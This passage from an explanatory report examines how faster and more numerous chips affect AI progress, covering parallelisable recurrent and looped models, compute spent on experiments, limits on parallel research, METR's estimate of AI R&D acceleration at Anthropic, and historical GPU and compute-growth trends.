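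Danieli and colleagues, at Apple, found a way to train nonlinear networks in parallel too. They treat all the states in a passage as unknowns in one large system of equations and start with a guess for every state. Newton's method replaces the equations with linear approximations near the guess, a parallel scan solves those, and the solution becomes the next guess. Three rounds were enough for the networks they tested.

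The method was up to 665 times faster than a simple program that goes through the tokens in order. Mamba is a fairer comparison, and the forward pass of the method's recurrent layers was 1.5 to 2.6 times as fast as Mamba's for passages of 512 tokens. To keep the amount of computation manageable, the method prevents the parts of the state from influencing one another within an update, which gives up some of the power that makes nonlinear networks attractive.

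They then trained models of about 7 billion parameters, each on the amount of text suited to its size. Mamba-2, a linear design, had the lowest perplexity at 8.62 (lower is better), followed by the two recurrent networks at 9.16 and 9.19 and the transformer at 9.55. The recurrent networks also used other parts from Mamba, so their lead over the transformer may not come from recurrence.

Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, took the opposite approach and kept the full nonlinear update, running it in order and using it sparingly. They also made the state a matrix instead of a list of numbers, so it can hold far more information. The table shows results for models with 7 billion parameters, about 1.1 billion of them active for each token, each trained on 100 billion tokens of the same text. The hybrids have one attention layer in every eight.

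| Design | Reads a passage in training | Perplexity on WikiText | Average task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | all at once | 14.94 | 61.8% |
| GRU, an older nonlinear network | in order | 14.80 | 64.4% |
| Mamba-2 | parallel scan | 13.73 | 65.2% |
| M²RNN | in order | 13.80 | 65.2% |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | in parallel | 13.51 | 64.6% |
| The same hybrid with one M²RNN layer | one layer in order | 13.07 | 65.8% |

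The last two rows allow a rough comparison at equal training time. The M²RNN layer slowed training by up to 6%, so in the same time the model would train on up to about 6% fewer tokens. By the corrected scaling law, that would raise its loss by about 0.005. The drop in perplexity from 13.51 to 13.07 is equivalent to lowering the loss by 0.033. The two loss figures come from different texts, but the gain is large enough that the model with the extra layer would probably still have the lower loss after equal training time.

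Other results were less consistent. On LongBench, a set of tasks with long texts, one M²RNN layer raised the Gated DeltaNet hybrid's score from 23.1 to 30.4 but lowered a Mamba-2 hybrid's from 18.8 to 13.1. All the models used the same learning rate, which may have suited some better than others.

The serial layer also slows training more as passages get longer. In a test with the Mamba-2 hybrid, it cut training throughput by 1% at 4,000 tokens, 8% at 16,000 and 26% at 128,000. The test was deliberately unfavourable, because the chips had no other work to do while they waited. Even so, at 128,000 tokens the hybrid with the serial layer trained 2.6 times as fast as the transformer, because attention requires so much computation in long passages.

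### Looped models at equal compute

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, sends each token through the same block of layers several times. This adds dependent steps without adding parameters, and the model can still process a whole passage at once during training.

The extra passes cost as much arithmetic as extra layers would. To find out what they are worth, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models in which every token went through 20 layer calculations. In the ordinary models these were 20 separate layers. The looped models had fewer layers and used some of them two, four or eight times. The researchers added the loops to the usual scaling law:

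L = E + A ÷ (N_once + r^φ × N_rec)^α + B ÷ D^β

N_once counts the parameters used once, N_rec counts those inside the loop, and r is the number of passes through it. φ would be 1 if repeating a block were as good as adding new blocks, and 0 if repetition achieved nothing. The measured value was 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.53), so a block used four times is worth about 1.9 separate blocks. A looped model with 410 million parameters matched an ordinary one with 580 million but took as much compute to train as one with 1 billion.

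At equal compute, the models with four passes had losses 0.05 to 0.08 higher than ordinary models. A test with about 20 times as much compute gave a similar gap of 0.061. The gap should be about the same at equal time, since both kinds of model do the same arithmetic with the same number of layers in sequence. A better connection between the passes raised φ to 0.65, so the disadvantage can be reduced.

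Loss may not capture the benefits of looping. *CHASE* (2026) also finds that ordinary models have the best perplexity at equal compute, but that looped models remain competitive on tasks and sometimes do better. *LoopFormer* (2026) reports competitive results on reasoning tasks for a looped model trained on about 8 billion fewer tokens to keep compute equal. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference on mathematics problems, although their models may have been too small to show one.

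Looped models look better when training text is scarce. In *Loop Before You Leap* (2026), a looped model with 97 million parameters scored 76.2 on a grammar test, while a 48-layer model that needs the same compute to run scored 70.8. But the shallowest ordinary model scored 75.2, so most of the gap arose because the deeper models did worse on so little data. The deeper models had a lower training loss, which suggests that they memorised the training text.

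Some comparisons also match models on the compute needed to run them but not on the compute needed to train them. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a looped model that takes 1.4 times as much training compute per token as the larger ordinary model it is meant to match. *UpLoop* (2026) tries to eliminate this extra compute by training a shallow network first and using the compute saved for loops later. Ordinary layers are still the safer choice for a developer who wants the lowest loss from a given cluster.

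### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker's 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. One of her examples is neural networks, whose main ideas were decades old before GPUs made them practical. On this view, transformers may have displaced recurrent networks because they fit GPUs, and researchers may have neglected good serial designs because testing them took too long.

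The strongest evidence that hardware explains the decline of serial designs would be a serial design that beats the best parallel ones when both get the same data and equally careful tuning, but loses when both get the same time on GPUs. If serial designs lost even with equal data and tuning, hardware would be a poor explanation.

The evidence so far is mixed. In the tests by Mishra and colleagues, the old GRU had slightly lower perplexity than the transformer after the same number of tokens, so slow training may well have held it back. But it was much worse at finding facts in a text, averaging 25% against the transformer's 46%, and that weakness is unrelated to training speed. M²RNN's larger state raised the average to 38%. Researchers had little reason to look for such improvements while recurrent networks were so slow to train, which fits Hooker's argument but doesn't prove it.

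Spending on hardware could strengthen the effect. *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, considers what would happen to companies with tens of billions of dollars' worth of GPUs if the best training method became highly serial, for example with millions of small steps instead of hundreds of thousands of large ones. A run might then be able to use only a few dozen or a hundred GPUs, and the speed of a single step would matter more than the number of chips. A company whose chips were 50 times faster per step could finish a run in six months that would take its rivals 25 years. The essay puts the probability of such a change in training methods below 25%.

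## Estimate what faster and more numerous experiments add

Researchers can also use chips to improve a model before its training run begins, by running experiments to find better methods, as they did for Chinchilla. More chips allow more experiments at once, but many experiments build on an earlier one, so researchers have to wait for its result.

### How much compute goes into research

Companies spend only a small part of their research budgets on training the models they release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of three companies' spending on compute for research and development (R&D) went into final training runs.

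| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments at various sizes, synthetic training data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. To estimate what their final training runs cost, Denain and Wu divided each model's training FLOP by the speed an NVIDIA H800 GPU reaches in practice, which gave GPU-hours, and multiplied by a rental price. They assumed that GPUs reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining, and less in reinforcement learning, and that a GPU-hour costs $1.50 to $3.00. They repeated the calculation 50,000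 times with values drawn at random from ranges like these. Because companies pay for compute some months before a release, Denain and Wu matched each year of spending with the models released one quarter later.

MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because it depends on a single video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% confidence interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is somewhat too low because the R&D total still includes research on Hailuo.

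Final runs also account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. A dollar spent on experiments buys fewer FLOP because experiments fail, need debugging and leave chips idle between runs.

Even so, most of a company's research chips do work other than training the next release. If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model split its spending in the same proportion as OpenAI, its 1,000 chips would do about 160 days of other R&D work for each 17-day final run. A forecast that applies a hardware speedup only to the final run therefore leaves out most of the hardware's work.

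### A chain of ten experiments

Suppose a research project consists of ten two-week experiments, and researchers need the result of each one to design the next. The project takes 20 weeks. With ten times the chips, a laboratory can run ten such projects at once, but each still takes 20 weeks. If each experiment finishes in half the time, the project takes ten weeks.

The laboratory could also use its extra chips to speed up each experiment. The table uses the assumption from the earlier Amdahl's law estimate that 11% of an experiment's original time stays fixed no matter how many chips the experiment uses.

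| Hardware and how the laboratory uses it | Time for a chain of ten | Experiments finished in 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Original cluster, one chain | 20 weeks | 10 |
| Original number of chips, each twice as fast | 10 weeks | 20 |
| Ten times the chips, ten chains at once | 20 weeks | 100 |
| Ten times the chips, five chains at once | 11 weeks | 90 |
| Ten times the chips, one chain | 4 weeks | 50 |

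Running five chains looks like a good compromise because it nearly halves the waiting time and reduces the number of experiments by only a tenth, whereas running one very fast chain reduces it by half. The figures for faster experiments are probably optimistic, since experiments usually train small models, which have less arithmetic to divide among chips.

Researchers also need time to read the results and plan the next test. If that takes two of each experiment's 14 days, training twice as fast cuts the experiment to eight days rather than seven, and the project takes a little over 11 weeks rather than ten. Even with infinitely fast chips, the project would take 20 days.

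Extra chips can still shorten a project a lot if most ideas fail. Suppose each of the ten stages needs one successful idea, and one idea in ten works. A laboratory that tests ideas one at a time needs about 100 experiments, which take 200 weeks. If it tests ten ideas at once, each round has a 65% chance of at least one success, so the laboratory needs about 15 rounds and finishes in about 31 weeks. Ten times as many chips make the research about 6.5 times faster, even though each experiment takes just as long.

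The next tenfold increase helps much less. With 100 ideas in each round, almost every round succeeds, and the project takes 20 weeks. Beyond that, more chips can't shorten the project unless they also shorten the experiments. The example assumes the laboratory has 100 different ideas worth testing at every stage.

### Trammell's limit on parallel research

Economists usually model research without such a limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a standard formula:

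growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is the number of researchers and A is the level of technology. The exponent λ measures how well research divides among people, β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances, and α is a constant. If λ is 0.7, ten times as many researchers make progress five times as fast, and 1,000 times as many make it 126 times as fast. Adding researchers has diminishing returns, but there is no upper limit on how fast progress can become.

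Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. He argues, for example, that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Having two teams do the same work doesn't help either, since a second copy of a design adds nothing.

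Trammell therefore adds a second input, which he calls parallelisation technology: whatever lets researchers divide work, do it at the same time and combine the results. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is one example. The scarcer input, either the researchers and their equipment or the technology for using them together, then limits effective research input. In the chain of ten experiments, chips are the limit at first. Once the laboratory can test 100 ideas per round, the limit is the two weeks each round takes.

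The distinction matters most if AI systems take over AI research. Better algorithms would then allow a company to run more automated researchers on the same chips, and those researchers would find still better algorithms. Trammell describes three possible outcomes:

1. If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the limit never matters, and progress accelerates as the usual models predict.
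2. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technology under study, progress still accelerates, but less quickly.
3. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

Trammell sees two sources of the limit in AI research. Experiments contain calculations that must be done in sequence, so extra compute lets more experiments run in parallel without shortening any of them. Researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work and learn from one another's results. AIs doing research should find this easier than people do, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their logs directly. Trammell expects this to greatly increase the number of researchers who can work together, though not without limit.

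The limit applies only to gains from greater numbers. AI researchers could also get better at choosing experiments, and a company could make these researchers think in more varied ways. Trammell considers their current similarity a severe weakness, since many copies of one model tend to share the same biases.

Nobody has measured how close AI research is to such a limit. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. The comparison would show when additional agents begin to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools postpone that point. All groups need to work for the same length of time, because otherwise the results would mix the inefficiency of working in parallel with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

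### The case that software progress would accelerate

Trammell qualifies the argument in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought. Forethought asked whether AI systems that fully automate AI research could keep accelerating progress without new chips.

How much faster and more numerous experiments add depends on the returns to research effort. If each doubling of effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software, the same chips can run more than twice as many automated researchers, which more than doubles research effort again. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) states the same condition, but adds that the improvements have to reduce the compute needed to run each researcher. If they only make each researcher more capable, the number of researchers stays fixed, and exponential growth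 can't continue in the paper's model.

Forethought used past data to estimate the returns to research effort. The compute needed to train a language model to a given level had halved about every eight months, and the cost of running one had halved about every 3.6 months. The first figure leaves out improvements made after pretraining, and the second includes savings from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, so Forethought estimated that efficiency had doubled about every six months. It judged that research effort had probably grown more slowly than efficiency, which would put the returns above one.

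The data come from a period when the numbers of human researchers and chips grew at a moderate pace. Trammell accepts them as evidence that progress could accelerate, but they can't show a limit that appears only when the number of researchers grows very quickly.

Forethought also thinks better algorithms could shorten experiments and training runs. If efficiency doubles in six months, researchers can repeat a two-week experiment in one week on the same chips, provided the time is spent on arithmetic. This would raise Trammell's limit, because each result would arrive sooner. In the past, however, developers have used better algorithms to train stronger models, and their largest runs have become longer, so shortening runs would require them to give up some scale.

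In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add feedback from the wider economy, where higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation, fully automated software research and 5% automation in other sectors led to a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough, but they assume the speed of that spread rather than measuring it.

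### The slow corporations argument

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, approaches the question with three imaginary companies. All have the same total compute, equal to one H100 GPU running for 10 million years, but their staff have very different amounts of time.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
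| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading company | Mixed, as at a leading company | All among the world's best |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they can do 50 years of work in one calendar year. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. If having slower and fewer researchers would reduce progress that much, they argue, having faster and more numerous ones should increase it by a similar factor. They estimate that AutomatedCorp would progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of 20 times.

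They account for work being harder to divide among more people. For the increase from 800 to 4,000 staff, they use an exponent of 0.7, so five times the people do 5^0.7, or about 3.1, times the work. For the increase from 4,000 to 200,000, they use 0.3, so 50 times the people do only 50^0.3, or about 3.2, times the work. Critics have replied that even this may be too generous, since 1,000 research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and more groups are harder to manage. But the argument holds even if the extra staff are discounted heavily, because most of AutomatedCorp's assumed advantage comes from how fast each researcher works.

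The experiments are a more serious difficulty. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore differences in how long the companies can run their chips, because they want to isolate the effect of labour. In reality, AutomatedCorp can run its chips for only one calendar year. A two-week experiment still takes two weeks, and ten run one after another take 20 weeks. A researcher who thinks 50 times as fast would experience each two-week wait as nearly two years.

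While experiments run, fast researchers could plan better ones, examine partial results or stop hopeless runs early. They could also choose smaller models. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that AutomatedCorp's algorithms can already train a model roughly as capable as GPT-4 in a week on 100 H100s. Runs this small would let the company test many ideas at once, but each result would still take a week. A speedup of 20 is therefore plausible only if much shorter experiments can answer most research questions.

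### Whether small experiments predict large ones

A contest called the NanoGPT speedrun shows how much faster small experiments can become. Entrants use eight H100 GPUs to train a language model with about 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 on web text. Between 2024 and 2025, they cut the training time from 45 minutes to less than 3. At three minutes per experiment, a program could run 480 experiments one after another in a day, and more than 8,000 in the 17 days that the 70-billion-parameter model takes to train.

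The contest has produced at least one method that works at a much larger scale. Keller Jordan and other entrants developed Muon, the optimizer that may also allow larger batches, and used it to set speedrun records in 2024. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025), researchers at the Chinese company Moonshot AI found that for larger models they needed to add weight decay and adjust the size of the updates for matrices of different shapes. With these changes, Muon was about twice as compute-efficient as AdamW in their tests, and Moonshot later used a version of it to train Kimi K2.

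Such gains may be smaller when optimizers are compared more fairly. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned ten optimizers with equal care on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The best alternatives to AdamW, including Muon, were about 1.4 times as fast at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. They also found that many earlier studies had exaggerated the benefit of new optimizers by comparing them with a badly tuned AdamW.

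The advantage need not shrink with size. The modified Muon from 2026 had a clear lead over ordinary Muon in the largest runs its developers tried. Developers can't tell from a small test whether a method's advantage will shrink, so they usually repeat a promising experiment at several sizes before they trust the result. Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024 that changes that help at small scales can hurt at larger ones.

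The difference is large when improvements build on one another. Suppose the chain of ten experiments produces ten improvements whose effects multiply.

| Gain in compute efficiency per improvement | Combined gain | Fall in the example's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times, as in the small models | 29 times | 0.071 |
| 1.1 times, as in the larger models | 2.6 times | 0.024 |

By the corrected scaling law, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.053. Depending on how well its methods transfer, the same research project is worth either clearly more than a tenfold increase in compute or less than half as much. The speedups from speedrun methods are also measured at an easy target, so they may disappear in a long training run.

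Some questions also need a large model from the start. Researchers can't learn how to improve a model's use of software tools by studying one that is too weak to use any. Experiments on these questions stay long and expensive, and a cluster can run only a few at a time.

### Measured speedups at Anthropic

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

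Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other companies, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

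Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR's staff are confident of this and guess that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though they consider that share very uncertain. They think other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR reported no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR's finding is compatible with Trammell's model, because a limit on parallel research could lie well above the present number of AI researchers.

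Earlier estimates were lower. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, listed several measures of how much AI speeds up research staff. A METR study of coding put the speedup at 1.04 to 1.2 times, which is probably an underestimate because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees surveyed in April estimated 4 times on average. Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 times for research labour as a whole.

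In a discussion of an essay by Thomas Kwa of METR, one reader argued that easier coding lets a team test more ideas without finding good ones any more often. If so, code output can rise much faster than useful results, and measuring it isn't enough to estimate what the extra experiments add.

After METR's report, the same forecasting group revised its view in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even its most aggressive model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. The group now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Several of its methods extend recent trends, which would be misleading if the time experiments take began to limit progress before then.

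### From research speed to model quality

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's figure to work out how much faster the researchers themselves must have become. Total progress comes from training compute as well as better methods, so doubling it without faster growth in compute requires methods to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding those methods takes labour and compute for experiments. If both matter equally, a simple model is:

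speed of research ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

Making research 2 to 3 times as fast with the same experiment compute requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about 10 times, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally reported about 12. Cotra compares the tenfold increase to giving each researcher ten days of work for every day that passes, which helps much more than hiring ten people per researcher.

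By the same formula, ten times the experiment compute with the same labour would make research roughly √10, or 3.2, times as fast. The formula gives the same result whether the compute comes from faster chips or more chips, but extra chips could help less in a project with long chains of experiments. If their exponent were 0.3, the value Greenblatt and Lifland use for very large increases in staff, ten times as many chips would make research only twice as fast.

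Epoch AI's figure for progress in algorithms is a threefold gain in training efficiency per year. If the developer in the example did research at twice the usual speed, its gain over a year would be ninefold, and at 3.2 times the usual speed about 32-fold. That is 3 to 11 times the gain from a year of ordinary research, and it would lower the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model's successor by about 0.03 to 0.05. The upper end is as good as ten times the compute for the final run, and later models would benefit too. That end of the range is also optimistic, because one developer's chips don't make ideas from others arrive any faster, and new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

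## Check the estimate against what past speedups brought

Developers have had large hardware speedups before, so past results can show whether faster training led to better models. In three early cases, it is fairly easy to trace how researchers used the speedup. Later figures cover far more compute, but they combine the effects of faster chips, higher spending and better methods.

### Three early results on graphics cards

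Until about 2009, researchers trained most neural networks on ordinary processors (CPUs), which do only a few calculations at once. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, instead used an Nvidia GTX 280, a graphics card with 240 small cores. They trained deep belief networks, an early kind of layered network that learns from unlabelled data. The card was 13 times as fast as a dual-core CPU for the smallest network and 73 times as fast for the largest, because larger matrices gave its cores more to do at once. Training the largest network, which had 45 million parameters, on a million examples took 29 minutes instead of 35 hours.

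The researchers used the speedup to train larger networks. One with about 100 million parameters took around a day instead of several weeks, while the published networks they listed had fewer than 4 million. They expected larger networks to perform much better, but they measured only running time, so their results don't show whether error fell. Networks this large could also be trained on CPUs. Ranzato, Monga and colleagues trained one with a billion connections for three days on 16,000 CPU cores in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2012).

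Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, did measure the error. They used the same model of card, which ran the forward and backward passes 40 times as fast as a CPU. They used the time saved to train larger networks on more varied data, slightly distorting all 60,000 training images before each pass through the set so that a network rarely trained on the same image twice. They used plain gradient descent and updated the network after every image, so the card could divide only the work within each step.

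| Hidden layers | Parameters | Training time | Error on test digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 million | 23 hours | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.3 million | 44 hours | 0.46% |
| 4 | 6.7 million | 67 hours | 0.41% |
| 5 | 12.1 million | 115 hours | 0.35% |
| 9 | 8.9 million | 108 hours | 0.44% |

At a fortieth of the speed, the best network would have taken about six months to train. It got 35 of 10,000 test digits wrong, compared with 39 and 40 for the best earlier methods, which were more complicated. Cireşan and colleagues call this significantly better, but a difference of four or five digits could easily be due to chance. The improvement over an earlier plain network, which got 70 wrong, is much more convincing. Training time alone is not enough, since the nine-layer network in the last row of the table trained for almost as long as the best one and got 44 digits wrong.

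The best-known early result is AlexNet, the image classifier that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained the 60-million-parameter network for five to six days on two GTX 580 GPUs, making about 90 passes through 1.2 million images. They give no speedup over a CPU, but they write that GPUs had become powerful enough to train large networks of this kind. Their entry's five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, and a single network had an error of 18.2%.

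Most of the lead over the runner-up came from using a different kind of model, which GPUs had made practical. A smaller comparison in the same paper is a better guide to the effect of extra hardware alone. Krizhevsky and colleagues also trained a network on one GPU, with half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers (the layers that scan an image for patterns). The two-GPU network took slightly less time to train, and its error was 1.2 percentage points lower. In this case, doubling the hardware improved the model because the researchers used it to train a larger network.

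Better methods mattered too. One change to the network's arithmetic made a smaller test network reach a fixed training error six times faster, and the researchers write that they could not have experimented with such large networks without it. They used some of the time saved for dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to prevent memorisation. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps.

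"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" (2012) suggested that its results could be improved "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". Image classifiers did improve greatly. By 2018, the DAWNBench competition required an error of no more than 7% on the same kind of test, and the best entries trained a model to that level in under half an hour. But those entries also used newer network designs, so they don't show how much waiting for faster hardware would have achieved on its own.

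### OpenAI's four periods

OpenAI's 2018 analysis of training compute divides the years up to 2017 into four periods. The table converts its figures to FLOP.

| Period | Hardware for large results | Compute per result (FLOP) | Main constraint or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2012 | Rarely GPUs | Mostly below the later range | Few researchers used GPUs |
| 2012 to 2014 | 1 to 8 GPUs | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ | Few had the infrastructure to train on many GPUs |
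| 2014 to 2016 | 10 to 100 GPUs | 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ | Diminishing returns to data parallelism |
| 2016 to 2017 | More GPUs, TPUs and faster links | Up to 300,000 times AlexNet's | Methods that could use more chips |

Before 2012, the compute used for the largest AI training runs doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law, the long-running trend in the cost of computing. It then began to double every 3.4 months.

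The period from 2014 to 2016 is the most relevant to a forecast. Researchers could get more chips, but according to OpenAI, larger runs had limited value because data parallelism brought diminishing returns. One would expect diminishing returns once batches exceed the critical batch size, but OpenAI gives no measurements to support its explanation.

The limit rose when researchers found other ways to use the chips. Goyal and colleagues showed how to train with much larger batches. Other projects ran many separate calculations at once. One automated search for better network designs trained 12,800 small networks on 800 GPUs over 28 days. The program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and many such games can run at the same time.

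OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase in training compute ends with AlphaGo Zero, which makes the trend look steeper than it was for most models. Epoch AI leaves AlphaGo Zero out of its own trend because most of its compute went into simulating games. Epoch AI also sees compute growth slowing later, which it tentatively attributes to runs above about 10²² FLOP needing large dedicated clusters and better hardware.

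### What has driven compute growth since 2018

According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI divides the growth since 2018 among three sources.

| Source | Growth per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 times | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 times | 33% |
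| Faster chips | 1.41 times | 27% |

The three rates multiply to 3.6, less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly for total compute, because Epoch AI lacks some of the data for many models. The table covers the ten largest models at each point in time. The fivefold trend is based on the top five, where additional chips account for 48% of the growth. If runs have become 1.4 times longer and chips 1.41 times faster each year since 2020, the number of chips per run must have grown about 2.5-fold a year to produce the fivefold trend.

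Faster chips therefore account for only a small part of the increase. Growth of 1.41 times a year multiplies compute by only about 8 over six years. Under the corrected scaling law, one year's improvement in chip speed would lower the loss of the 70-billion-parameter example by 0.009, compared with 0.039 for the full fivefold increase.

Most of the rest comes from higher spending. Epoch AI finds that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, while chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these give 5.2-fold annual growth, close to the growth in compute. If companies stopped increasing their budgets, most of that growth would stop even if chips kept improving at the same rate.

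The supply of chips is also growing more slowly than the largest training runs. The combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Even if runs keep getting longer, the clusters that train the largest models have to become 3.6 times faster each year to sustain the fivefold trend. Each generation of models would then use a larger share of the world's chips, which can't continue indefinitely.

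### How much better algorithms contributed

A model can also improve because its developers use compute more efficiently. OpenAI's 2020 study found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute than in 2012. Moore's law would have made the same calculation 11 times cheaper over that period, so algorithms contributed more than hardware. Together, the two made an AlexNet-level classifier nearly 500 times cheaper to train.

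The study covers only a few tasks and counts only the final training run. It also measures how little computing researchers need to repeat an old result, which can understate how much algorithms contributed to new ones. OpenAI points out that when a new capability first appears, better algorithms may have reduced the computing it requires from an impossible amount to a merely large one.

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language-model algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of that gain. They trained small networks, removed improvements one by one and measured how much more compute each network needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the tested improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain over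 an LSTM, an older recurrent network, whereas multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Even with published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, the total gain at this small scale was below 100-fold.

The missing gain appeared when they trained the networks at several sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at an easy target loss to 29-fold at a harder one, and reached 352-fold when extrapolated to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. Better advice on dividing compute between parameters and data added a further factor of 3.7, and all other improvements a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold.

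On these figures, progress can't be split cleanly between hardware and algorithms. A laboratory that still had 10¹⁶ FLOP per run would have gained about 20-fold from better algorithms, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law gives over ten years. The large gains went to developers who also had large clusters. Some of the progress that Ho and colleagues attribute to algorithms therefore depended on more chips, and slower hardware growth could slow algorithmic progress too.

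The 352-fold figure is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, whose largest transformer had 29 million parameters. Researchers have also put far less effort into tuning large LSTMs than large transformers, and better settings might narrow the gap. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used the scores of released models to look for algorithmic progress, measured both as less compute for the same capability and as more capability for the same compute. It had too little data on models of different sizes to test whether the gains depend on scale.

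Measured progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers would show algorithmic progress of 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but none compared with an ordinary transformer. An old baseline can therefore make progress look fast even when developers have found nothing new.

Progress in language models divides roughly into the fivefold growth in compute and a yearly algorithmic gain of 2.1-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) or 2.8-fold (Ho and colleagues).

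| Source | Growth per year | Share of the combined growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | about 2.5 times | 35% to 40% |
| Better algorithms | 2.1 to 2.8 times | 32% to 39% |
| Longer runs | 1.4 times | 13% to 14% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | 13% to 15% |

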